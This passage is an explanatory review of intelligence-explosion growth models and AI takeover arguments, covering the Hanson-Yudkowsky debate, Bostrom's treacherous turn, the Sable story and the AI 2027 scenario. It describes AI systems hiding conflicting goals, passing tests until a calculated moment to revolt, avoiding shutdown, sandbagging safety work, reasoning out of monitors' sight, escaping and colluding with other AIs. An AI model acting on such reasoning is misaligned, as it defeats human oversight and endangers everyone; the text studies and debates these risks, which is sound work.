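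Adding researchers doesn't always shorten a round of improvement. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it, because someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it before starting on the next. In AI research, too, many calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can divide the work, learn from one another's results and put the pieces together.

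Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, doesn't treat this as a permanent barrier, because better tools can increase the number of researchers who work usefully at the same time. If those tools improve at least as quickly as the supply of researchers grows, the standard prediction of an explosion still holds. If they improve more slowly than that but still faster than technology in general, the explosion is slower. If they improve only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it indefinitely. Nobody has measured how quickly such tools improve. Trammell suggests giving a fixed research problem to ever larger groups of AI agents to see when extra agents stop helping.

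### An infinite score and the four phases

A real system could reach infinity on some measures without doing anything impossible. Ord's example is the average time between a system's failures at a certain kind of task. Suppose the system fails once in a hundred hours, then once in a thousand, and finally never. Its average time between failures is then infinite, though its success rate has risen only from just below 100 percent to exactly 100. Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, which results from how they describe an object and disappears when they describe it differently.

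The time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, works in a similar way. It is how long a skilled human needs for the tasks that an AI system completes half the time. A system with an infinite horizon could do tasks like those in METR's test perfectly at any length. It might still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing power. Even with unlimited computing power, an AI system might be weak at work that nobody can clearly score, since much recent progress has come from training on problems with checkable solutions. Thorstad demands a measure on which intelligence explodes, and anyone who offers one therefore also has to show that it covers more than a narrow set of skills.

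Replacing a measure with its logarithm causes less trouble. If a quantity grows without limit by a certain date, its logarithm does too, so the date of the singularity doesn't change. But growth that is super-exponential in the original measure may not be super-exponential in its logarithm, which supports Chalmers's warning about rescaled measures.

Ord expects the limits on generation time and on ability itself to produce four phases:

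- At first, human researchers do the work and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
- AI then takes over more of the research and shortens the rounds. The growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential.
- Once the rounds can't get much shorter, A grows exponentially again at a much faster, machine-driven pace.
- Finally the gains run out. Growth slows and A levels off, so that the whole of the last stretch turns out to be part of an S-shaped curve.

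He considers this course quite plausible, provided that each round improves A by roughly a constant percentage. The plateau could be far below perfect intelligence. It might reflect the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or a lack of training data about things people seldom write down. An explosion might also stall early because of some limitation in the AI system that started it, so explosions that began with different systems could end at different levels.

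Estimates of the height of the plateau are little more than informed guesses. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assumed that software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before it reached its limits. If efficiency grew 16-fold each year, as in the example with the three-month minimum, the smaller improvement would take about 5 years and the larger about 13. The height of the plateau strongly affects how capable the machines finally become, but the plateau would not protect people until most of the explosion had already happened.

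### Estimates of the returns to AI research

Whether AI research could speed itself up depends on how λ compares with β. Eth and Davidson estimate this with a quantity they call r, which is called the returns ratio here because r is also the exponent in Ord's equation. The returns ratio is the number of times that software doubles in efficiency or usefulness when the total research effort so far doubles. In the simple model it equals λ/β, so with λ at 0.5 and β at 0.4 it is 1.25, while Ord's exponent is 1.1. Both are above 1 when λ exceeds β.

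They explain it with an imaginary AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, after which the same hardware runs two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and so on, and the total time converges on eight months. New ideas get harder to find in both cases, but only in the second does the workforce grow faster than the difficulty.

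Nobody can yet observe the ratio for fully automated research, so estimates are based on research done by humans. Analysts measure how quickly some kind of software became more efficient and compare that with the growth in research effort, usually approximated by the number of people in the field.

| What improved | Central estimate of the returns ratio | Range given | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
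| Training of image-recognition systems | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Eth and Davidson |
| Data needed for learning by trial and reward | 1.6 | none | Eth and Davidson |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | none | Eth and Davidson |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 | none | Eth and Davidson |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tadepalli |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Tadepalli |
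| Running AI models at a fixed level of performance | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

Eth and Davidson's best guess was a ratio between roughly 1 and 4. This was higher than most of the separate estimates because several kinds of software improvement multiply one another, and because efficiency figures miss abilities that older systems lacked entirely. They thought each reason might double the ratio. But all the data come from years when computing power was growing fast, which let researchers run more and larger experiments. If computing power stayed constant, they put the ratio between about 0.5 and 2. That range includes both a fizzle and an explosion, and they judged an explosion "at least decently likely".

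Tadepalli, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, argues that AI systems that do research must both become cheaper to run and learn to do a growing share of research tasks. If only the cost falls, progress is limited by how fast humans can do the remaining tasks. If only the range of tasks grows, the same computing power has to be spread over more work. An explosion therefore needs a ratio above 1 for both cost and range of tasks.

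He bases his estimate for cost on two growth rates. The efficiency of AI systems at a fixed level of performance has risen about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at the leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these rates is 1.07. For the range of tasks, he gets 3.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. He derives this partly from METR's time horizons, assuming that an AI system can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. This is a strong assumption because a short task can be harder than a long one.

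Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges in the published evidence, and 49 percent gave an explosion. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. Most of the uncertainty comes from one input, the rate at which AI systems become more efficient, for which existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, while 85 percent of the fastest fifth did. The post *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds suggestive but highly uncertain signs of increasing returns and argues for experiments designed to measure them.

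Feedback through the rest of the economy might make an explosion easier. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of sectors in which progress in one field helps research in others and higher output pays for more research. Growth can then be explosive even if the ratio in software alone is below 1, as long as all these feedbacks together are strong enough to make up for new ideas getting harder to find. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also ran a simple simulation with numbers chosen to match recent AI progress. When AI took over all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, the model reached a singularity in less than six years. Models in this tradition treat feedback as continuous, with no minimum time for building a chip plant or finishing a training run, so Ord's theorem gives a reason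 to doubt the singularity, though not the acceleration before it.

More data on past growth can't show whether there will be a singularity, because Ord's two conditions depend on the entire future course of the process. If an AI system's ability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, and the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, ability would grow only as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would never reach a singularity, although many people would expect one from the first three months. A returns ratio above 1 is evidence that progress will accelerate for some time, but it doesn't show for how long.

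### Fast change without a singularity

Whether self-improvement leads to a singularity matters much less over the first few years than it does in the mathematics. Suppose AI takes over all AI research and the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month. At a returns ratio of 1.07, each doubling takes about 4 percent less time than the last, and 12 doublings, a 4,096-fold improvement, take about nine and a half months. At a ratio of 0.95, each doubling takes about 4 percent longer and there is no singularity, but the same improvement still takes only about 15 months, so a government would hardly be safer.

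Eth and Davidson make a similar point with a ratio of 0.7. The doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so progress slows down. Software would still become about 30 times as capable in about ten months, at a time when AI systems could already do all the work of AI research. With a ratio of 3, the doublings would take 30, 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. People would have weeks to react instead of months, but a law or treaty that took two years to negotiate would come too late in either case.

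Even a constant speedup in research can cause trouble. Ord considers a case in which AI makes research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve. Safety research might not speed up as much, because some of it depends on watching how people and institutions respond to a new system over time. If a regulator needed a year to study each generation of AI systems, what used to be ten years' worth of newer systems would arrive before the study was finished.

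A constant speed-up would also widen the gaps between competitors. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months, so a laboratory six months ahead of its rival has software about twice as efficient. If both worked ten times as fast and the rival remained six months behind, the leader's software would be ten doublings ahead, or about a thousand times as efficient. The growth equations have no variable for power, so they can't show what the leader or its AI could do with that advantage.

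## The case for a sudden takeover by one system, and Hanson's reply

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, spent several weeks arguing on their shared blog about whether one AI project could pull so far ahead that it would take over the world. Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the transcript of a live debate from 2011. "Foom" is their sound effect for an AI improving itself extremely fast. Both expected machines to bring faster change than anything in history, but they disagreed about whether it would happen inside one project or across the whole economy.

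### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team combines some deep insights of its own with published research and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. The AI then improves until it is far more capable than anything else. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, quotes his definition of fast as "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". By the end, the AI could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades, probably including machinery that builds things molecule by molecule.

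Yudkowsky's main reason was that the processes behind past improvements had stayed nearly fixed while their products accumulated. Natural selection produced brains, but brains hardly changed how natural selection works. Human brains then produced science, but science did not change the brain. An AI that could redesign itself would break this pattern, so he thought past growth curves were a poor guide to what it would do.

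In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky argued that a feedback loop of self-improvement should either fizzle out or explode. For progress to continue at a pace that humans find comfortable, returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate, and he thought this unlikely. A commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky's own example of a feedback loop was compound interest, which works at any rate. Money earning 2 percent a year, for instance, keeps growing without exploding. The growth equations also weaken the case for a sharp divide, because returns just above and just below the threshold between the two outcomes produce similar progress at first.

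Yudkowsky also described jumps that don't depend on self-improvement. Suppose an AI running on a thousand processors is improving so slowly that its planned changes will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents a great many, and gains 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if that makes it only ten times as fast at improving itself, the changes will take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement to its code will run on 10,000 times as much hardware. Yudkowsky thought a successful AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, whereas human ancestors took about five million years to grow brains five times as large.

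He expected another jump when an AI could do AI theory as well as the people who write the textbooks, because it could then redesign every part of itself. He also thought that computers already had much more speed than anyone knew how to use. Neurons fire about a hundred times a second, while processors in 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second. Whoever first worked out how to make such chips think well would benefit from all that speed at once.

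Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years rather than a week. Hanson answered that if people could see the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of". The timescale matters because an AI that takes over within a week doesn't need to hide, since no government could organise a response in time. If it needs two years, it must stay hidden, or its opponents must fail to act on what they see.

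### Bostrom's ratio and the decisive advantage

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the case a more systematic form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to his chapter on takeoff, sets out the relation he used:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, weighted by how skilful that effort is. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose human researchers supply 10 units of effort, the AI adds one unit for each point of its intelligence, and recalcitrance is 10. When the AI is at 2 points, total effort is 12, and dividing by recalcitrance gives a rise of 1.2 points a month. At 10 points, the AI contributes as much as all the humans do, and the rate is 2 points a month. Bostrom calls this the crossover, because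 from then on most of the improvement comes from the AI's own effort. At 90 points, total effort is 100 and the rate is 10 points a month.

But if recalcitrance has risen from 10 to 100, the rate at 90 points is only 1 point a month. Progress is slower than at the start, even though effort has grown more than eightfold. The returns ratio also compares growth in effort with growth in difficulty.

Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. His fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, his moderate one months or years, and his slow one decades or centuries, so six months, which many writers would call fast, counts as moderate. He expected effort to surge as people invested in a promising project, and again as the AI took over the work. He also thought recalcitrance might be low, because unused hardware and the contents of the internet would be available to the first system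 able to use them. *Superintelligence 6* includes the objection that this case is weak, because stocks of unused hardware and text can be used only once and people have probably used up much of them already. Falling hardware prices also help every software project, not just AI.

The ratio is also closer to a definition than to a law. Nobody has a way to measure recalcitrance except by seeing how much progress a given effort brings, which is too late for a forecast. People can use the ratio to say where they disagree, but not to predict how long a takeoff would last.

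Bostrom argued that a fast takeoff could give one project a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to achieve complete domination of the world. Whether a project gets one depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between the leader and its nearest rival. If the gap is six months, a three-day takeoff ends before the rival's begins, but a ten-year takeoff overlaps with the rival's for nine and a half years. In the fast case, Bostrom thought, the winner would probably become a "singleton", a single power that makes the highest-level decisions and that nobody can challenge.

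The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies that Bostrom is concerned with intelligence as the ability to solve practical problems and shape the future, and that an AI need not be all-powerful to have a decisive advantage over humanity. Intelligence defined this way brings power almost automatically, but the definition leaves open whether an AI that gets better at writing AI software also gets better at persuading officials, winning wars or running factories. Chalmers had listed these as separate abilities that might not rise together.

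### Hanson's reply: knowledge is spread out

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool. The company plans to develop a set of tools that help improve one another, keep the gains to itself, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He thought a sensible investor would want very good reasons to believe in the plan.

He then described a real team that came close to trying it. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart saw that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in San Francisco. Yet the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate among many builders and users. Yudkowsky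 answered that Engelbart's tools did too little to improve the minds of the people who made them, a limitation that an AI rewriting its own mind would not have.

Hanson sees intelligence as being good at many mental tasks, each needing its own methods and knowledge. He compared the hope of inventing it in one place to a blacksmith in the year 1000 expecting to forge "industry" and wave it about in the town square. Firms that sell their improvements also earn money for further research and can buy improvements from others, while a secretive project has to do everything itself. Better software would speed up work outside the project too, so feedback alone wouldn't put the project ahead.

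Yudkowsky thought that AI projects would have little to trade with each other. Two AI systems with different designs might both learn what an apple is, but each might store the concept in a form the other could not read. Hanson expected designs to converge on shared standards, as they had in most industries, and thought that projects that started from scratch on their own would lose to groups that could pool their work.

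Hanson also doubted that anything could grow as much as the argument required. He estimated that an AI would have to improve by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week to go from weaker than one person to stronger than the whole world. Yudkowsky said he instead expected some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before it could build molecular machinery, with further growth after that. This is easier to believe than Hanson's version, but it makes the takeover depend on a technology that nobody has built.

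### Past changes in the growth of the whole economy

Hanson based his other argument on economic history. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he divided the human past into eras in which the population or the economy doubled at a fairly steady rate.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before | Doublings in the era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | – | 9 |
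| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times | 10 by 2008 |
| Hanson's next era | a week to a month | 60 to 250 times | unknown |

Each change of era took much less time than one doubling in the era before it. Farming spread in a few thousand years, and industry in a few hundred. If the next change followed this pattern, Hanson wrote, the world economy would soon double in between a week and a month. His own figures give a slightly slower result, since 15 years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 is about three months. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, he wrote, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth, and it might grow a millionfold within two more years.

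Hanson thought that only a substitute for human labour could have such an effect, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. His candidate was brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running a copy of it on a computer. The first such machine might cost many billions of dollars to build, but the first copy might cost only millions and the millionth perhaps thousands or less. Workers would then be as easy to make as software, and the economy could grow as fast as people and machines could build computers. This sudden growth wouldn't require the copies to become more intelligent than people, so Hanson's forecast doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

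In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson also draws on history to argue about who gains. Early humans displaced their rivals entirely, because the two groups could hardly trade or learn from each other. Farming spread in roughly equal parts through farmers taking over land and neighbours copying them. Industry started in a few places, but those places needed the rest of the world economy, and other countries could copy them. With each change the gains spread more evenly, which Hanson takes as a reason to think it less likely that a single AI project would take everything.

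Yudkowsky complained that this kind of argument turns into "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the past events that suit it. He thought the origin of natural selection and the arrival of human minds were better comparisons. Hanson replied that economists had at least tested their ideas about growth on real cases, while Yudkowsky had made up new categories for the occasion. Hanson admitted that three events provided only weak evidence. They give just two ratios between growth rates, and the eras differ in so many ways that the next ratio could easily fall far outside the range. Still, they show that it takes something more unusual than a clever new factor to change the growth rate of a whole economy.

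Hanson gives good reasons to doubt that one firm's machine would rule the world, but weaker ones to think that humans would keep control of a world full of machines. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, too fast for any parliament to follow. He expected that wages might fall below what people need to live on, while those who owned land or machine businesses became enormously rich. He thought that robots well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate people, just as right-handed people don't plot against left-handed ones. But left-handed people are about as powerful as everyone else, and when one group has been far stronger than another, as European colonists often were, trade has been poor protection for the weaker side.

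### A sudden strike without an explosion

An AI could also take power suddenly after its abilities had risen slowly for years. Suppose it has goals that conflict with those of the people who run it, and knows that they will retrain it or shut it down if they find out. While it is weak, its best plan is to behave well, pass its tests and earn trust until it expects a revolt to succeed. Bostrom called the moment of revolt the "treacherous turn".

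The AI's behaviour changes suddenly because it revolts only once its chance of winning passes a threshold. Suppose that chance rises from zero by one percentage point a month, and that the AI values victory at 100 points, continued service at 10 and getting caught at zero. Revolt becomes worth more than service when the chance of winning passes 10 percent. The AI therefore behaves perfectly for ten months and revolts in the eleventh, though it improved just as much in every earlier month. A more patient AI would have a higher threshold, because waiting would improve its odds.

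None of this requires an intelligence explosion. Even if the AI doesn't improve, its chance of winning rises when people give it more to control. A system that writes reports for an army would have much more to fight with if it were put in charge of the army's supplies and drones. The AI only has to win one conflict that it has prepared for and its opponents have not, whereas in Yudkowsky's 2008 story it must outperform everyone else put together at research.

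In 2008 Hanson asked why people couldn't test and monitor AI systems as they approached human level, and slow down when necessary. Hanson and Yudkowsky did not settle the point, but Yudkowsky thought that passing tests could not guarantee good values, because the AI would finally act in conditions that differed from those of the tests. An AI might also behave well in tests while planning to betray its overseers later, so good behaviour does little to show that it is trustworthy. Overseers would need other evidence, such as plans read from the system's internal workings.

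The argument has weaknesses of its own. It assumes that the AI has lasting goals beyond its current task, that it can hide them from people who study it closely, and that it can judge its chances in a kind of conflict that has never happened. A less careful system might also try too early and warn everyone. Defenders of the argument reply that a system able to hide 95 percent of a plot would know that the other 5 percent could give it away, so it wouldn't start.

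But waiting is also risky for the AI, because its makers may replace it with a new model that has different goals. If the chance of replacement is 5 percent a month, and the chance of winning still rises by one percentage point a month, an AI that cares only about winning should act once its odds reach 19 percent, because after that it loses more by risking replacement than it gains from another month of preparation. Such an AI would probably fail, and people would learn from the failure. Replacing models quickly might therefore expose hostile systems before they become unbeatable, though people would run a large risk, about one in five, of losing control of the world.

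### The takeover story of 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, combine a jump in capability with a planned betrayal in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their central claim is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, every human will die. The middle of the book tells a story about a fictional AI called Sable, which they present as an illustration, not a forecast. They compare themselves to someone playing chess against the best program, who can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them.

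The story starts from the claim that engineers grow modern AI systems by training them, and so don't choose the goals the systems end up with. A new method and a huge amount of computing power then let Sable think at length in a form that its overseers can't read. It works out that its goals conflict with theirs and hides the conflict. Copies of it escape the company's control, acquire money and computers, and persuade or pay people to do things for them.

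Sable can't kill everyone at this stage, because it still needs people to run the power plants and chip factories. Instead, it spreads a disease that weakens humanity and makes the survivors depend on AI. It becomes a true superintelligence only later, when it has far more resources, and humans die as it puts the planet to its own uses. The initial jump and the betrayal are sudden, but the AI spends a long middle period building up its position in the physical world. The authors thus accept part of Hanson's point that a mind in a box depends on a large economy, but they answer that it could use that economy while hiding from the people in it.

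The philosopher William MacAskill and Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that the book's argument relies on a sudden leap from systems too weak to be dangerous to a system too strong to stop, and that the book does little to defend this assumption. If abilities rise in smaller steps, researchers can study each generation's failures and use trusted systems to help check the next. MacAskill also disputed the book's comparison of AI development with evolution, which shaped humans to have children but produced a species that invented contraception. Unlike evolution, AI developers can plan ahead, inspect a model, change its training and try again. An AI whose values are slightly wrong might still not aim to take over the world.

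Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this by arguing that, however smooth progress is, there will be a first time when an AI could take over, and everything people have learned by then will come from systems that could not. Small steps don't remove this problem, but they make the last systems people study before that point much more like the first one that could take over. The confidence in the book's title is therefore justified only if there is also a large jump in capability or good reason to think that people would waste the warnings they got.

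### What the record since 2008 supports

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson foresaw how AI would develop. In a 2008 post, Yudkowsky described telling an acquaintance that he was "emphatically not" using neural networks, which all the leading systems now use. He expected a few deep insights to matter more than data or hardware. Instead, laboratories train models on enormous amounts of text using billions of dollars' worth of chips, and nobody could do that unnoticed in a basement.

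Hanson favoured brain emulation and defended Cyc, a project whose staff entered millions of facts by hand, but neither route produced today's systems. He called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right mathematical design could produce human-level intelligence. Language models have come much closer to this than he expected. But he also said that an AI would have to inherit much of what humans had already learned, and these models do so by training on human writing.

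His prediction about competition has held up better. In *How Different AGI Software*, he argued that if AI was like other software, many teams would share in creating it and none would be very far ahead. In 2026 several laboratories offer models of similar ability, and a rival usually matches a leader's advance within months. This did not happen quite as he imagined, since the leading laboratories rarely trade parts of their models and each trains its own largely from scratch, as Yudkowsky expected. They have stayed close because researchers change employers, methods leak or are published, and everyone can buy similar chips and collect similar text. Hanson had listed such leaks among the things that keep competitors level.

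The close race is good evidence against a basement project surprising the world. It's weaker evidence about what would follow if AI took over AI research, because human researchers have set the pace so far. If research sped up, the same lead of a few months would mean a much larger gap in capability, as Eth and Davidson's figures showed. Hanson's next era hasn't begun either. World output still grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years.

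Close competition both weakens and strengthens the betrayal argument. An AI planning a revolt would face rival systems of similar strength, some of which might detect the plot or help people stop it. But a company may run a very large number of copies of the same model, and these might share a goal and need little communication to act together. Competition also gives companies less time to test each new model and more reason to give it control of valuable work before a rival does.

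## AI 2027: a takeover scenario with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives dates for nearly every step of a machine takeover, from the clumsy AI agents of mid-2025 to the death of almost everyone in mid-2030. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. Like the story of Sable, the scenario combines a jump in capability with a planned betrayal, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues meant it as a forecast and invited people to check it.

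Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors wanted the forecast to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, although a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for human-level AI, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it even odds, were somewhat later.

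### Nine months from coder to superintelligence

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which trains its AI systems above all to do AI research. The scenario uses a "progress multiplier" to measure how much AI speeds up that research. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI.

| Date in the scenario | System | What it can do | Multiplier |
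|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Codes well under close management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly matches the best research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Codes better than any human, faster and more cheaply | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | Does most of the research itself | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | Dominates the company's research | 25 |
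| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Does AI research better than any human | 50 |

In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI 2027 counts as equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. Research goes only four times as fast, because experiments still need computing power and people still have to choose which ones are worth running. OpenBrain then trains Agent-3 to make those choices, and by September 300,000 copies of Agent-4 make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

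The multiplier applies only to algorithms, which AI 2027 credits with about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, which continues at its usual pace, so the tenfold speed-up in June makes overall AI progress only about five times as fast. AI 2027 also expects the gains from research to run out. If research at ordinary speed would have reached its limits in five to ten years, research at a hundred times that speed would reach them in 18 to 37 days.

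In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, nine months after the superhuman coder. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought progress during 2027 might plausibly be up to five times faster or slower, so the nine months could be anywhere from about eight weeks to nearly four years.

### How the overseers lose their grip

OpenBrain gives each system a written set of goals and rules and trains it to follow them, but cannot check whether the training worked. Agent-3 tells researchers what they want to hear. Agent-4 wants to keep doing research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown, and it is willing to deceive the company to do so. AI 2027 says that nobody knows what goals such a system would have, and that it depicts one possibility because the story needed one.

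A technical change in March 2027 makes the deception harder to detect. Earlier systems reason in written notes, which people can read. Agent-3 instead passes long strings of numbers back to itself. These may carry over a thousand times as much information, but nobody can read them directly. AI 2027 says that no leading company was known to have built this into its best models at the time of writing. It concedes that if the first systems to automate AI research still think in mostly honest English, people will notice bad goals much more easily and the scenario becomes more hopeful.

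Even so, the overseers catch Agent-4. When they add random noise to its workings, it gets better at some safety research, as if it had been doing that work badly on purpose. Probes that work a little like brain scans also keep finding thoughts of deception and takeover. But the probes sometimes raise false alarms, and DeepCent, a Chinese rival that has stolen a copy of Agent-2, is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The government puts its own people on a joint oversight committee, which votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

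OpenBrain then retrains Agent-4 until the warning signs disappear, but the problem remains. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests, so it has no need to risk an early revolt. In November the company sets Agent-4 to monitor Agent-5, although the two are working together.

In the scenario, Agent-5 might be able to stage a coup in December 2027, but people could probably still shut it down. Instead, it makes itself useful to ministers, generals and members of Congress until they can hardly work without it. *AI 2027* claims this would make sense even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. If that is right, losing control depends less on superhuman persuasion than on how readily officials hand over decisions to a system that gives good advice. *AI 2027* describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible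 chance of controlling their own future, though most people spend it enjoying a booming economy and new apps.

### Two endings

In the story's second branch, OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with the ones its makers intended, and shuts it down. AI 2027 presents this branch as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. Rodriguez and Cox describe the two endings as human extinction and "an irreversible concentration of power". In the second, only a few people may hold control, and most could lose their influence without any AI takeover.

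*AI 2027* doesn't recommend either course. In the 2026 sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to a mutually verifiable ban on runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of both scenarios, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the change should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

In the ending in which humans lose, Agent-5 persuades American generals in 2028 that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both governments create special economic zones, where an AI plans everything and ordinary regulations don't apply. Agent-5 directs human workers through their phones and glasses as they build factories, and most of what the factories make goes into building more factories. By the end of the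 year, the factories produce a million robots a month.

The Chinese system recognises what Agent-5 is doing, since it would do the same if it could, but it makes a deal with Agent-5 instead of exposing the plot. In 2029 the two governments celebrate a treaty under which a single new system, Consensus-1, replaces both AIs. Consensus-1 is supposed to serve everyone, but it serves the goals of the two AIs that designed it. By now people know that the machines could overpower them. But most diseases have cures, everyone has a generous income, and people become more trusting with each week that passes quietly.

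By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. For about three months Consensus-1 builds around the remaining human areas, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it decides that people are too much in the way of further expansion. It releases a dozen biological weapons that spread without symptoms, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

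By 2035 they have launched trillions of tons of planetary material into space and turned it into rings of satellites around the Sun. Data centres, laboratories and particle colliders occupy the Earth's surface. Bioengineered creatures descended from humans, as corgis are from wolves, sit in office-like rooms and excitedly approve of everything they see. Only stored genomes and some brain scans remain of ordinary humans and of every other animal and plant.

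| Period | Machine capability | Transfer of power | Physical world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 to February 2027 | Speeding up | Slow | Slow, apart from new data centres |
| March to September 2027 | Very fast | Under way inside OpenBrain | Slow |
| October to December 2027 | Very fast, up to superintelligence | Very fast; humans lose their last good chance | Slow |
| 2028 | Far beyond human level | Armies and agencies hand over what is left | Fast; a million robots a month by December |
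| 2029 | No longer the deciding factor | Finished, though people still hold their offices | Fast; new zones around the world |
| January to June 2030 | No longer the deciding factor | Finished | Very fast; then the deaths |
| July 2030 to 2035 | No longer the deciding factor | No humans left | Very fast; the Earth's surface and nearby space |

In the scenario, about thirty months pass between the loss of control and the deaths, and for most of that time the average person is better off than ever. Someone judging the danger by the landscape or the machines' behavior would start to worry in 2030, more than two years too late. Events move suddenly early on, when capability and power both shift within a year, and again during the killing, which takes a few hours.

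The last physical steps in the scenario are the least convincing. AI 2027 estimates that the robot economy would double in about a year on its own, and somewhat faster while it can trade with humans. It also describes growth speeding up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, which would shorten today's doubling time from some twenty years to about eight months. At that rate, production would rise from one million robots a month at the end of 2028 to about three million in early 2030. The scenario has the robot economy filling large parts of the ocean by then, but the world's carmakers already build more than seven million vehicles a month without filling any of it.

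The scenario therefore needs growth to become much faster during 2029, and AI 2027 suggests ways that it might. A car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, many plants and insects double in weeks, and an artificial alga that doubled twice a day could cover the oceans in two months. But these comparisons don't show how to build machines that could copy themselves, or whether there would be enough energy and raw materials.

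### The argument over the forecasting model

All later dates in the scenario depend on the date of the superhuman coder. That date came partly from a computer model that extended the trend in METR's time horizon, which had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. In some versions of the forecast, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

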